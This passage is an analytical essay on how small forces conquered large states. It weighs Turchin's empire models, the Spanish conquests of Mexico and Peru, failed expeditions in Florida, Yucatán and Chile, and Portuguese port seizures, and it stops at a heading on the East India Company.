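Peter Turchin noticed this pattern before he helped build the simulation. In *A theory for formation of large empires* (2009), he counted more than sixty empires before 1800 that controlled at least a million square kilometres. Over 90 percent arose in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi desert. He argues that nomads and farmers drove each other to unite. Raids gave farming states a reason to combine, larger farming states gave the nomads a reason to form bigger confederations, and so on. He accepts that empires also formed in other ways. The Incas, for example, built theirs without a steppe frontier or horses.

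The 90 percent figure depends somewhat on how empires are counted. Book and Sword points out that the list treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state but counts each Chinese dynasty separately, which makes northern China look more exceptional. The dry belt is also much larger than the steppe frontier, so an empire beside the Sahara counts towards the total without necessarily supporting the theory about nomads on horseback. Turchin also knew the pattern before 2013, so the simulation is better evidence that his mechanism could have produced the pattern than that it actually did.

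Later research has used Seshat, a database of past societies that Turchin helped to create. Researchers can use it to compare societies by their institutions and weapons as well as their area. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of attempts to study history quantitatively, lists Seshat studies that test competing causes of social complexity. In *Rise of the war machines*, for instance, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) charted military technologies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Another review, *Spread of the cycles*, describes a "competitive ratchet" in which productive farming supports armies, war favours larger states, and those states farm even more productively.

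This research gives resources and inherited technique a large role in the growth of states over centuries. It explains much less about why a particular small force could defeat a particular large state, because the cumulative process it describes depends on the average result of many wars.

### Predicting places without predicting founders

A model that leaves out leaders could accurately predict where empires arose even if leaders mattered enormously. Suppose ten ambitious chiefs live near the steppe in every century, and the ablest always builds an empire. The region would produce an empire each century, and a model based only on location would predict this correctly, even though ability determined which chief succeeded. The model would be just as accurate if the successful chief were chosen at random.

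The test also captures little about when empires formed or how fast they grew. Turchin and colleagues score each square by how often it belonged to a large state over a thousand years, so an empire that forms fifty years late, or takes a century to grow instead of a decade, may hardly change the score. The remaining 35 percent of the variation includes errors in the atlases, luck and other factors the model omits, so it can't all be attributed to leaders.

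The model can't produce some of the most dramatic conquests. Only farming squares can attack, so no army can come from the steppe as the Mongols did.

*Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (Bennett, 2016) shows more clearly what such models miss. It ran a different simulation on the same map, in which states expanded as their warrior elites multiplied, then broke apart in civil wars when the elites ran out of new land. The model reproduced much of the overall spread of farming states, but it did not produce the Roman, Persian or Tang empires, and some expansions came at the wrong time.

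Bennett's result shows that two quite different mechanisms each reproduce a good part of the broad pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern which is correct. Individuals may also have mattered, though the result isn't evidence that they did. Rome may be missing from the model's results because the model has no Roman generals, or because it lacks Roman institutions or enough detail about the Mediterranean.

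The answer to the replacement test therefore depends on the scale. These models suggest that if one founder had died young, someone else would probably still have built large states in northern China or Mesopotamia eventually. They give no reason to think that a substitute would have conquered the same lands within the same twenty years.

### How often did coalitions stop a rising power?

Turchin's simulated states never form alliances, so a growing empire can always fight its neighbours one at a time. The gambler's ruin model showed that this is a huge advantage. Balance-of-power theory holds that real states join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them. If such alliances usually worked, rapid conquest of a whole region should be rare.

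Balance-of-power theory grew up around modern Europe, where several great powers survived side by side for centuries. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested it on a much wider range of cases in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and three of them later edited a book on the subject, *The Balance of Power in World History*. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), whose writer also reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence rules out the theory's stronger versions. It finds that a weaker version holds up only if it separates what states try to do from what results. States may try to balance against a rising power and still end up under its rule.

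Levine and Modica's finding that hegemonies prevailed about 37 percent of the time supports the same conclusion. That is too often for balancing to be a law, but we can't tell from the figure how many of the years without a hegemony were due to coalitions. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early and lasting unity to a core of very productive farmland in the north, whereas mountains and other barriers divide Europe's best land. If that is right, geography explains some of the division that the theory attributes to alliances.

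Taagepera's data suggest that would-be hegemons faced problems besides enemy coalitions. He calculates an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight, so that four equal states count as four but one giant and three tiny ones count as little more than one. Measured by area, this number has fallen for 5,000 years, from perhaps a million to 24 in 1995. Measured by population, it had already fallen to about five by 100 CE and has shown no lasting decline since. Large empires kept forming, but they kept breaking up, sometimes without an enemy coalition. Taagepera's figure for the Mongol empire's area drops from 24 million square kilometres in 1309 to 11 million in 1310, when the empire split into separate Mongol states.

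## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

We can't learn from data on whole empires why one small force beat one large state. We can learn more from the records of Mexico and Peru, because they describe Spaniards fighting with and without local allies, and sometimes under different captains. But most of the writers had something to gain. Cortés wrote to justify himself to his king, and Huber and Schwaller (2025) point out in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* that all the surviving Indigenous texts about the war in Mexico were written after it, by people living under Spanish rule.

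### Cortés in Mexico

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities that took tribute from much of central Mexico. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake. The governor of Cuba sent expeditions to the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518 and chose Cortés to lead a third. The governor then changed his mind, but Cortés sailed anyway in February 1519. Cortés founded the town of Veracruz on the coast and had its council elect him captain. According to *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)*, this put him directly under the Spanish crown rather than under the governor.

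His army changed greatly in size over the next two years. Most of the figures below come from *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig 2016). The last count of Spaniards adds the three land columns of about 200 men each to the ships' crews, which made up a third of the Spaniards according to Mira Caballos (2021).

| Date | Event | Spaniards | Local allies with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1519 | March inland | about 300 | about 50 warriors, 200 porters |
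| November 1519 | Entry into Tenochtitlan | about 250 | a few thousand |
| June 1520 | Return to Tenochtitlan | about 1,300 | about 2,000 |
| July 1520 | Arrival in Tlaxcala after fleeing the city | fewer than 500 | unknown |
| May 1521 | Start of the siege | about 900 | 60,000–75,000 |

In September 1519 Cortés reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that was losing a long war against the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans fought him for about three weeks. He lost more than 45 men and nearly ran out of food. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed his force if they had kept fighting, but they offered him an alliance instead.

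Cortés and his new allies went on to Cholula, a nearby city that had recently sided with the Aztecs. There the Spaniards killed the king and hundreds of nobles. On 8 November they entered Tenochtitlan. The emperor, Moctezuma, welcomed them, and six days later they took him captive.

In April 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez landed with the force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with 266 Spaniards and won, though Hassig credits bribes and treachery more than fighting. Meanwhile Pedro de Alvarado, whom Cortés had left in the capital with about 80 men by Hassig's count, massacred unarmed Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés got back in with his enlarged army but couldn't get out until the night of 30 June. More than 860 Spaniards died in the escape, and Cortés lost all his cannon. Moctezuma died in the last days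 before the escape, either murdered by the Spaniards or stoned by his own people.

Cortés set out for the lake again at the end of December. His allies included Ixtlilxochitl, who wanted the throne of Texcoco, the second city of the empire. Texcoco's king soon fled, which gave the Spaniards a base on the shore. They spent the spring attacking the cities around the lake, suffering several defeats, and began the siege of Tenochtitlan on 22 May 1521. It ended on 13 August, when the crew of a Spanish ship captured the new emperor, Cuauhtemoc, as he fled in a canoe.

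Spaniards made up only 1 or 2 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Hassig puts their share at no more than 1 percent. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives a higher estimate of up to about 1,400 Spaniards alongside 80,000 allies, which is still less than 2 percent. It also roughly estimates that 20,000 allies and fewer than 900 Spaniards died.

### Pizarro in Peru

Pizarro reached the Incas at the end of a civil war. Sheppard's *The Inca Civil War* recounts that when the emperor Huayna Capac died, the throne passed to his elder son Huascar in Cuzco, while another son, Atahualpa, stayed in the north. The brothers went to war, and Atahualpa's generals had just captured Huascar when Pizarro marched into the mountains in 1532.

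Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, rejects the usual description of Pizarro and Atahualpa's first meeting, on 16 November, as a battle. The two sides had been exchanging messages, and Pizarro had offered to fight Atahualpa's enemies for him. Atahualpa came to the square at Cajamarca on a litter, with an unarmed bodyguard singing and clearing the road, while many of his veteran soldiers were still in camp a few miles away. The Spaniards had put cannon on a platform and hidden horsemen in the surrounding buildings. They attacked at a signal, seized Atahualpa and massacred those who couldn't escape the square.

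Osprey Publishing gives Atahualpa 80,000 men against 169 Spaniards with 69 horses, a ratio of more than 470 to one. But very few of those 80,000 men were in the square at Cajamarca, and the Spaniards never fought the full army. The Lanchester calculations of how effective each Spaniard must have been therefore don't apply to Cajamarca.

Atahualpa offered to fill one large room with gold and two with silver in return for his freedom. The Spaniards took the treasure, executed him in 1533 and chose another Inca prince to replace him. Reinforcements under Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, joined them that year, and the Spaniards reached Cuzco before the year ended. There they enthroned a prince named Manco, who led a major uprising against them in 1536. According to History of War's *Cuzco 1536-37*, the Incas besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for almost a year but failed to take the city.

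The Spaniards had local help in Peru too. Dyck notes, for example, that thousands of Cañari warriors went with Sebastián de Belalcázar when he marched into what is now Ecuador.

### Steel, horses, guns and ships

Indigenous armies in Mexico could withstand Spanish weapons. Three hundred Spaniards with cannon, steel swords and cavalry could only hold off the Tlaxcalans, and an army of 1,300 lost two-thirds of its men escaping from Tenochtitlan. This record doesn't support the older account, in which the Spaniards won because nobody could withstand their weapons. Cartwright, in *Conquistador*, still describes those weapons as "all but invincible" against Indigenous warriors.

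Hassig better explains what the weapons did. Armies in central Mexico fought in formation with similar arms, so neither side could easily break the other's line. Spanish guns, crossbows and small cannon could break a line from a distance, but the Spaniards were too few to charge through the gap. The Tlaxcalans had enough men to do so. Hassig argues that they saw this while fighting Cortés and wanted him as an ally for that reason.

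The campaigns suggest that weapons and numbers multiplied each other's effect. Tlaxcala was losing to the Aztecs without the Spaniards, the Spaniards failed when they had few allies, and the two won together. The comparison is rough, because by 1521 smallpox had struck, many Aztec nobles were dead and Texcoco had changed sides.

Spanish guns still mattered at the end of the siege. Inside the city, Aztec troops kept beating the allied armies, so Spaniards with firearms dressed in local clothing and hid among the allies to draw the Aztecs into attacking. Gunpowder ran so low that Cortés had a catapult built, but it threw stones no higher than itself. Hassig thinks a few more weeks of fighting would almost certainly have turned the siege against the attackers.

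Control of the lake depended on 13 brigantines, small sailing ships that each carried a cannon. They protected the soldiers on the causeways from Aztec canoes and stopped food and water from reaching the city. The brigantines were arguably a joint Spanish and Indigenous resource. *Masters of the Land* describes how Indigenous workers felled and shaped the timber, carried it more than 60 miles to Texcoco and dug a 1.7-mile canal to the lake. Some 40,000 people worked on the canal in shifts for 50 days. About 2,000 Texcocan canoes fought alongside the ships.

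Guns mattered less in Peru. According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, Pizarro had only a dozen, which were difficult to load and fire. Steel mattered far more, because Spanish swords and lances cut through the Incas' quilted armour, while Inca clubs rarely killed a man in a steel helmet. The historian Matthew Restall also considers the sword more important than the gun or the horse. The art historian Samuel Edgerton replies in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004) that Restall badly underrates the charging lancer, against whom the Aztecs and Incas had no effective defence.

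The siege of Cuzco is better evidence on this question than Cajamarca, where almost any weapon would have worked against unarmed people in a closed square. By 1536 the Incas had fought the Spaniards for years, and at some point in the war they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. They still couldn't take the city. This suggests that the Spaniards had a large and lasting advantage in weapons and in skill at using them, though Andean soldiers also fought on the Spanish side in these wars.

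### Smallpox

Smallpox arrived with Narváez's men and spread through the Valley of Mexico from mid-October 1520. By then Cortés had already entered Tenochtitlan, captured Moctezuma, and been driven out by the Aztecs, so smallpox can't explain those first two successes. Hassig estimates that it killed about 40 percent of the people of central Mexico within a year. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, died of it after ruling for only a few months.

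Smallpox helped the attackers only to the extent that it hurt the defenders more. The Spaniards' allies also lived in central Mexico, so they were exposed to smallpox too. If it killed 40 percent of the soldiers on both sides, the ratio of their strengths would stay the same, and so would each side's chance of winning under the ratio form of the contest success function.

Smallpox probably hurt the Aztecs more than the Spanish-led alliance, for two reasons. Many Spaniards had survived the disease as children, so the alliance lost few of the gunners and crossbowmen it relied on. The Aztec empire also needed a strong ruler to keep its tributary cities loyal, and smallpox killed the emperor Cuitlahuac soon after his predecessor died in the war. Hassig notes that neither Cuitlahuac nor his successor, Cuauhtemoc, had a chance to reassert control over those cities.

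Without smallpox, Tenochtitlan might well have held out in 1521, if the siege was as close as Hassig believes. But Cortés could have tried again, because ships would have brought more men and gunpowder after the hurricane season. A second attempt might have been harder, since the Aztecs would have used the delay to rearm and punish disloyal cities. Hassig nevertheless considers Spanish expansion into Mexico probably inevitable, and thinks it made little difference whether the conquest came in 1521 or a few years earlier or later. If he is right, smallpox may have affected only when the empire fell.

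Disease may have mattered more in Peru, although it played no visible part at Cajamarca. Many accounts blame smallpox for Huayna Capac's death. If they are right, an epidemic that spread ahead of the Spaniards caused the civil war that let them in.

### Whose war was it?

Restall is the best-known critic of the older story. Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* summarises his view that local allies so outnumbered the Spaniards that the conquest was in many respects a civil war. Camilla Townsend presents Malintzin, the enslaved woman who interpreted for Cortés, as an adviser and strategist. Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk edited a volume on the Indigenous people who served in Spanish campaigns across the region.

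Restall later went further in his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the same title, Restall argues that Cortés controlled very little. On this account, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula to punish the city for deserting them. Moctezuma let the Spaniards in because he wanted to add them to his collection of rare animals and unusual people. The siege was a war between groups of local nobles, in which leading families of Texcoco abandoned the Aztecs and joined Tlaxcala.

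Much of this is convincing. Hassig also thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the massacre, and that Indigenous leaders commanded whenever large armies fought. The allies had good reasons of their own to fight, since Tlaxcala wanted to defeat an old enemy and Ixtlilxochitl wanted a throne. Cortés needed them even to understand where he was. In Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the archaeologist David Carballo says Cortés "was being coached all the time" by Native peoples.

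But Cortés had some control over the alliance, and the revision goes too far if it makes him a puppet. During the siege he hanged Xicotencatl, a Tlaxcalan leader, for desertion, though Hassig suspects that Xicotencatl was only going home for the farming season. A puppet could hardly have hanged an allied leader and kept the alliance together. Cortés also persuaded tens of thousands of allies to keep fighting when they were needed in their fields. He knew that storms would soon stop the ships that brought his gunpowder, and he apparently didn't tell his allies.

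Nor does the Spaniards' tiny share of the army show that they mattered little. Tlaxcala had plenty of soldiers before 1519 and was losing.

The explanation of Moctezuma's motives is weaker still. The Spaniards' lodging near his zoo is weak evidence of his intentions, though Cañizares-Esguerra accepts the explanation as proved. Moctezuma may have wanted to study the Spaniards, avoid a battle at harvest time, or keep them where he could kill them.

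Indigenous sources deserve as much suspicion as Spanish ones. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to stress how much they had contributed, and in 1565 they wrote a list of questions about their services to the crown and chose 17 Spanish veterans to answer them. In the foreword to Huber and Schwaller's book, Kevin Terraciano gives a more extreme example. Some late colonial documents claim that Don Zacarías de Santiago, a Tlaxcalan noble who visited the Spanish king in 1584, was a conquistador who had greeted Cortés in 1519.

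### Capturing rulers and other inherited methods

Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler who had agreed to meet them peacefully. Covey traces the practice to medieval Spain, where knights captured nobles in battle and ransomed them. Pizarro's men knew it from ballads about El Cid. Spanish forces had also captured the king of France in 1525, and the pope had surrendered to soldiers of Spain's king, Charles V, in 1527. Hostage-taking was therefore an established Spanish technique that any captain could have used, rather than an idea that Pizarro copied from Cortés.

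Historians disagree about what Pizarro hoped to gain by capturing Atahualpa. Osprey Publishing says he understood that whoever held the autocrat would control the state. Covey argues that he can't have seen it so simply, because coastal lords and Inca messengers had already told him that Huascar was the recognised ruler. Pizarro began treating Atahualpa as the legitimate Inca only after Atahualpa's men had murdered Huascar. Covey's version fits the Spaniards' behaviour better, since they used Atahualpa to collect treasure and then killed him.

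Holding a ruler gave a small force time to find allies and receive reinforcements, but it wasn't enough to win an empire. Hassig thinks Cortés ruled through Moctezuma for about eight months, while Restall denies that the emperor was ever a prisoner. Either way, the Spaniards could not use Moctezuma to stop the Aztec uprising, and the Aztecs soon had a new emperor. In Peru, Atahualpa's captivity gave the Spaniards a fortune and several months of safety, but the ruler they later installed in Cuzco rebelled against them within three years.

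The Spaniards had learned other methods in the Caribbean. Cortés took part in the conquest of Cuba in 1511 and worked there as a notary. This experience was useful later, when he needed a legal excuse for disobeying Cuba's governor. Even his use of ships on the lake had a precedent. In 1502 a Spanish general had moved part of his fleet overland to attack the Italian city of Taranto, and two of Cortés's men had served under that general.

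Spain's most important technique was perhaps the way it organised expeditions. Cartwright explains that groups of partners paid for the ships, men and horses, while the crown licensed them and took a share of the profits. Most of the adventurers failed, but the king lost little money when they did. With so many captains trying, one was likely to reach a divided empire eventually, even if none was exceptionally able.

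### Would another captain have done as well?

Restall argues that Cortés was mediocre. He had been a follower in Cuba, and his later expeditions to Honduras and California went badly. The Honduras campaign lasted nearly two years and killed many of his soldiers, and the rebel he had gone to punish was dead before he arrived. Judging Cortés by his whole career is fairer than judging him by his one great victory. But Honduras tested different abilities than Mexico did, and a man who could manage a coalition might still be bad at leading an army through a jungle.

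The massacre at the festival is close to a test of how another captain would have done in Cortés's place. Alvarado held the same city for a few weeks with some of the same men, and he provoked an uprising that nearly destroyed the whole expedition. This suggests that Cortés was better than his likeliest substitute, but the evidence is weak because Alvarado had very few soldiers and claimed to have discovered a plot, which was also how Cortés had justified the killings at Cholula.

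Cortés made some decisions that many captains would not have made. The 1518 expedition found the same coast and went home, while he broke his orders and marched inland. He recruited the army sent to arrest him, and he rebuilt his force after losing most of it. Hassig also praises his timing. Large Aztec armies could assemble only between the harvest and the spring planting, and Cortés mostly fought outside those months. But he can't have known this when he first landed, and Hassig calls the timing of his arrival fortunate.

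Cortés was also lucky in his interpreters. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard shipwrecked in the region in 1511, spoke Mayan. Malintzin, one of twenty enslaved women the Spaniards received from a people they had defeated, spoke both Mayan and the Aztecs' language, Nahuatl. Together they let Cortés negotiate with Tlaxcala and Moctezuma. He deserves credit for noticing how useful Malintzin was, though he came across her by luck.

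Pizarro, too, contributed mainly by disobeying. The king had approved a settlement of 250 Spaniards, and Pizarro was supposed to seek out native rulers peacefully. He brought fewer men than the contract required, failed to found a town at Tumbez on the coast, and went into the mountains after Atahualpa. Several priests had already gone back to Panama to complain about his leadership. A more obedient captain would probably have stayed near the coast and not captured Atahualpa.

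This doesn't make Pizarro more able than the obedient captain, because boldness can lower the chance of surviving even as it raises the chance of a spectacular success. On the night before the ambush, some of his men were so frightened that they wet themselves.

Other captains were ready to try to conquer Peru. In 1534 Alvarado arrived near Quito with 500 Spaniards and thousands of Guatemalans, and Almagro paid him to leave. If Pizarro had died at Cajamarca, a force three times as large as his would have reached the Incas within two years. But it would have faced an empire that had been warned and had perhaps reunited, and many of Alvarado's people had already died in the snow of the Andes.

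Restall wrote that other navigators would have reached America within a decade if Columbus had not. Edgerton objects to this kind of reasoning and asks whether any number of other artists could then have painted the Sistine Chapel ceiling in place of Michelangelo. The comparison doesn't work well, because another painter would have produced a different ceiling, while another navigator would have found the same continent. Conquest falls between the two, because another captain might have toppled the same empire but would probably have needed a different opportunity.

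### When was the conquest complete?

Both conquests were rapid if measured by the fall of the capitals. Tenochtitlan fell about two and a half years after Cortés sailed from Cuba, and Cuzco fell a year after the ambush at Cajamarca. Restall calls it a myth that conquest was complete when the capitals fell. Spain still didn't control all of central Mexico in 1525, and World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* describes a 36-year guerrilla war in Peru. The last independent Inca stronghold, Vilcabamba, held out until 1572.

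Many people also saw less change than the word "conquest" suggests. The Spaniards often governed through local nobles, who kept some of their authority. Stephanie Wood studied documents in Nahuatl for Huber and Schwaller's book and found little evidence that the writers considered themselves conquered. In the same book, Huber describes early Spanish rule as fragile and inconsistent, and suggests that its flexibility helped it last for 300 years.

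This makes the military achievement smaller than occupying an empire of millions in a year would have been. At first, both conquests were takeovers of working states, in which a few hundred men took the highest offices and most of the government below them carried on.

The political result is puzzling because the allies could have turned on the Spaniards once their common enemy had fallen, and some did. The Kaqchikels of Guatemala helped Alvarado against their neighbours and then rebelled twice, but he and his brother could use soldiers from Tlaxcala, Texcoco and even Tenochtitlan against local peoples. Each defeated or allied people supplied soldiers for the next war, while former allies had no comparable coalition of their own.

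Disease probably did more to secure Spanish rule than to win the first victories. According to Cartwright, Mexico's population fell from 25 million in 1520 to 3 million in 1556. Such estimates are very uncertain, but even a collapse half as severe would have weakened every people that might have resisted, while the Spaniards could replace their losses from overseas.

### Necessary causes and faster ones

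Allies were necessary in Mexico. Without Tlaxcala, Cortés would almost certainly have died in 1519. Even if he had survived, he would have had nowhere to go after fleeing Tenochtitlan in 1520. The case that allies were necessary is weaker in Peru, since Pizarro's ambush at Cajamarca needed none. But he could hardly have reached Cajamarca, or held Cuzco afterwards, if the Incas had been united and their subjects loyal.

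Spanish arms and the sea route that supplied them were necessary too. Every captain in the Caribbean had access to them, so they explain why Spaniards could overthrow these empires but not why Cortés and Pizarro in particular did. The capture of rulers and the first smallpox epidemic in Mexico seem to have sped up victory rather than made it possible. It is less clear whether the brigantines were necessary. Hassig sees little hope of starving the island city without them, but a captain who failed in 1521 could have built ships for a later attempt.

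Leadership mainly affected when the empires fell. Someone had to break his orders and march inland, and more cautious men than Cortés and Pizarro would have left both empires standing for a while. But Spain had many ambitious captains with the same weapons and methods, so both empires would probably have fallen eventually without either man. The chance that one of those other captains would have succeeded depends on how often such expeditions failed.

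## European expeditions that failed, stalled or took generations

Captains with the same horses, steel and royal licences as Cortés and Pizarro set out for other parts of the Americas in the same decades. Some had fought in Mexico or Peru. Studying their expeditions partly corrects for the bias of looking only at successful conquests, because the men and their methods were much the same but the people they attacked were different.

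### Florida, Yucatán and Chile

Pánfilo de Narváez led the army that came to arrest Cortés in 1520, and nearly replaced him. Seven years later he left Spain with five ships and 600 settlers to occupy "Florida", which then meant the whole northern coast of the Gulf of Mexico. The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World* recounts what followed. Almost a quarter of the settlers deserted at the first port, and a hurricane off Cuba killed 60 others. The pilot aimed for the Mexican coast but landed them near Tampa Bay, 1,500 miles from their destination by land. Narváez marched inland with 300 people and never saw his ships again. The survivors built rafts and drifted to Texas, where most of them died of hunger and exposure. Only four men are known to have come out alive, in 1536.

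Narváez's failure is weak evidence that Cortés was better than his most likely substitute. Narváez had terrible luck with the weather, but he also hired an incompetent pilot and let his army and ships separate in unknown country.

Hernando de Soto is a cleaner comparison because he had already succeeded once, serving with Pizarro in Peru and coming home one of the richest men in Spain. He spent that fortune on an army of 622 volunteers, nearly four times the size of Pizarro's. American Heritage's *The Passion of Hernando De Soto* calls it the best equipped and most professional army that had ever left Spain for the New World.

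De Soto landed at Tampa Bay in 1539. His cavalry won in the open, and near the Suwannee River it routed about 400 warriors who had planned to ambush him. But the forest trails were too narrow for more than two riders abreast, and most of his opponents refused open battle. They burned their crops, hid their food and shot from behind trees. In one test, an archer's arrow pierced two plates of Milanese steel. At the town of Mobila in 1540, De Soto won a battle but lost his supplies in the fire he had set. The next spring, Chickasaw warriors raided his camp at night and killed a dozen Spaniards and at least 50 horses without losing a warrior. De Soto died of fever beside the Mississippi in 1542. About half of his army reached Mexico the following year, according to Lavender's *De Soto, Coronado, Cabrillo*, a handbook from the US National Park Service.

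De Soto also tried Pizarro's method of seizing rulers. He regularly arrested the local chief to get food, porters and safe passage, but each arrest helped him only as far as that chief's border. When he seized Tuscaloosa, a Choctaw chief, Tuscaloosa secretly sent for his warriors and prepared the trap at Mobila.

The Maya of Yucatán held out longer. Francisco de Montejo, who had sailed to Mexico with Cortés, invaded in 1527 and found more than a dozen independent provinces, so defeating one did not give him control of the others. He gave up twice, the second time after his soldiers heard about Pizarro's gold and left for Peru. His son founded Mérida in 1542 and then had to put down a large revolt. Further south, the Itza Maya kept their island capital until 1697, 172 years after Cortés passed through it.

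Spain never completed its conquest of Chile. Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south against the Mapuche, who had no king and chose war leaders as they needed them. They killed him in 1553. Their commander, Lautaro, had learned about horses as Valdivia's captive groom, and the Mapuche soon had cavalry. In 1598 they also killed the governor of Chile, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler in 1572. Within a few years the Spaniards had lost their mainland towns south of the Biobío river. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied their land in the late nineteenth century.

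| Leader and target | Force | Equipment | Leader's experience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 landed | Horses, steel weapons | Conquest of Cuba; lost to Cortés | Four known survivors |
| De Soto, Florida, 1539–43 | 622 | Cavalry, crossbows, guns, war dogs | Peru | About half survived; no colony |
| Coronado, American Southwest, 1540–42 | 300, plus several hundred Indian allies | Cavalry and infantry, long pack train | Provincial governor | Found no treasure and went home |
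| Montejo, Yucatán, from 1527 | About 400 at first | Horses, guns | Sailed with Cortés | Two failures; the north taken by 1547 |
| Valdivia, Chile, from 1540 | About 150, plus perhaps 1,000 Andeans | Horses, steel weapons | Peru | Santiago founded; the south never held for long |

### What the failed expeditions lacked

These failures happened even though the Spaniards had local allies. The Casqui, who lived west of the Mississippi, welcomed De Soto as an ally and joined him in attacking their old enemies, the Quapaw. The Xiu, a leading Maya family, sided with the Montejos. Such allies helped the Spaniards win local fights, but neither region had a central government that they could help the Spaniards take over.

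Food was a more serious problem. Pizarro's men could live off the storehouses of the Inca state. De Soto found full grain bins in some places, but no single chiefdom could feed his army for long, so he had to keep moving whether or not he had won anything.

He also had nothing to pay his followers with. The richest place he found yielded 350 pounds of river pearls, most of them damaged. When his supply fleet arrived on the coast, he hid the news because he expected his men to desert if they knew. In Mexico and Peru, by contrast, treasure rewarded the first soldiers and attracted more. Cumulative conquest needs an early prize large enough to fund the next step, and neither Florida nor Yucatán had one.

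We can't tell from so few cases which of these differences mattered most, because they tend to occur together. For example, a state that collects taxes usually has a ruler to capture, full storehouses and treasure. Still, the two richest and most centralised states fell fastest, which is the opposite of what the defenders' resources alone would predict. Hoffman (2015) likewise observes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Europeans struggled much more against less hierarchical peoples, such as the nomads of the Great Plains, who adopted some European weapons and fought a guerrilla war into the nineteenth century.

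Timing may explain part of the pattern. By the time De Soto and Valdivia set out, other captains had taken the richest known empires. Peoples such as the Mapuche also had decades to study Spanish methods, while the Incas had much less time before they lost their ruler.

### Counting the attempts

These failures bear on Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. If most expeditions of a few hundred men had toppled the states they attacked, an average captain would have had a good chance in Mexico, and Cortés's success would need no special explanation. If only one in twenty had succeeded, either Cortés or his target must have been unusual, or he was very lucky.

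A proper count should include every expedition that set out to conquer, whether or not it succeeded. The Spanish crown's licences would be a good place to start, because officials wrote them before anyone knew the result. De Soto was at least the fourth man to receive one for Florida, after Juan Ponce de León, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón and Narváez, and all four failed. But a count based on licences would miss expeditions like Cortés's, which had only a governor's permission and then lost it. For each attempt, the researcher would need the number of soldiers, their arms and allies, the leader's record and the strength of the target. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as success, because Yucatán could be counted as one slow success or as two failures followed by a success.

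It is unclear whether anyone has made such a count. *100 Years of Failure*, a podcast episode on the Spanish in North America, names the leaders of about ten expeditions and ends with two small outposts, St Augustine and Santa Fe. Its list is biased toward failure because it covers a region where Spain did badly, whereas a book about Cortés and Pizarro is biased toward success. The list is still enough to rule out the idea that a few hundred Spaniards could usually take over wherever they landed.

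### Albuquerque's ports

The Portuguese who reached the Indian Ocean around 1500 had no help from smallpox, because Asians had lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Their opponents also already had guns and steel. Even so, Afonso de Albuquerque took three major ports with forces not much larger than those the Spaniards used in America.

Albuquerque defeated Hormuz, an island kingdom at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1507 with six ships and 460 men, but he could not hold it and gained lasting control only in 1515. He attacked Goa, on India's west coast, in 1510 after Timoji, a local pirate, told him the city was poorly defended. Timoji also brought about 2,000 men. The ruler of Bijapur, the sultanate that owned Goa, drove the Portuguese out, but they returned that November with about 1,700 men and beat a garrison of at least 8,000. At Malacca in 1511, Albuquerque's men faced nearly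 twenty times their number and turned back war elephants with pikes. They then built a European-style fortress, which Hoffman considers virtually impregnable as long as ships could supply it. In 1568 it held out against a force ten times larger than the defenders and their allies.

In 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, with 1,700 Portuguese and 800 Indian soldiers, but failed to capture it. Accounts translated in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* describe soldiers crowding onto the scaling ladders until they broke. Albuquerque told his guards to prop the ladders up with their halberds, but the halberds broke too and the guards were crushed. One writer complained that the attackers also lacked proper battering rams, shields and picks. The Portuguese never gained control of the Red Sea, and d'Alos-Moner (2012) calls their attempt a failed conquest in *Conquistadores,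 Mercenaries, and Missionaries*.

Albuquerque captured Goa but failed to take Aden with a similar number of men, so neither his ability nor the size of his force explains the difference. Aden had strong walls, and his ladders were poor. In 1531 one of his successors attacked the Indian port of Diu with a much larger force of about 30,000 men, including more than 3,500 Portuguese soldiers, and lost to defenders with Ottoman artillery.

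Portugal did not take over a large state when it captured Goa, Malacca or Hormuz, though holding ports may still count as conquest, depending on what the conqueror gets from them. Bijapur survived the loss of Goa and was strong enough to besiege the city with about 100,000 men in 1570. Malacca's royal family re-established itself nearby, and Hormuz kept its own king under Portuguese control.

The ports did give Portugal power over trade. According to Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy*, the Portuguese required every ship in the Indian Ocean to buy a pass and attacked those without one. He calls this a protection racket because the pass mainly protected merchants from the Portuguese themselves. The Portuguese had too few ships to enforce it everywhere, but in 1518 the king received more revenue from spices than from the whole of Portugal.

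This was possible partly because the great Asian rulers didn't much care who controlled the sea. One ruler in Gujarat dismissed naval wars as "merchants' affairs", and the Mughal emperors found it cheaper to bribe the Europeans than to build a navy. Albuquerque's success is therefore good evidence that a small, skilled force can seize something valuable that stronger powers neglect, but not that it could have beaten those powers on land.

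### The East India Company in Bengal

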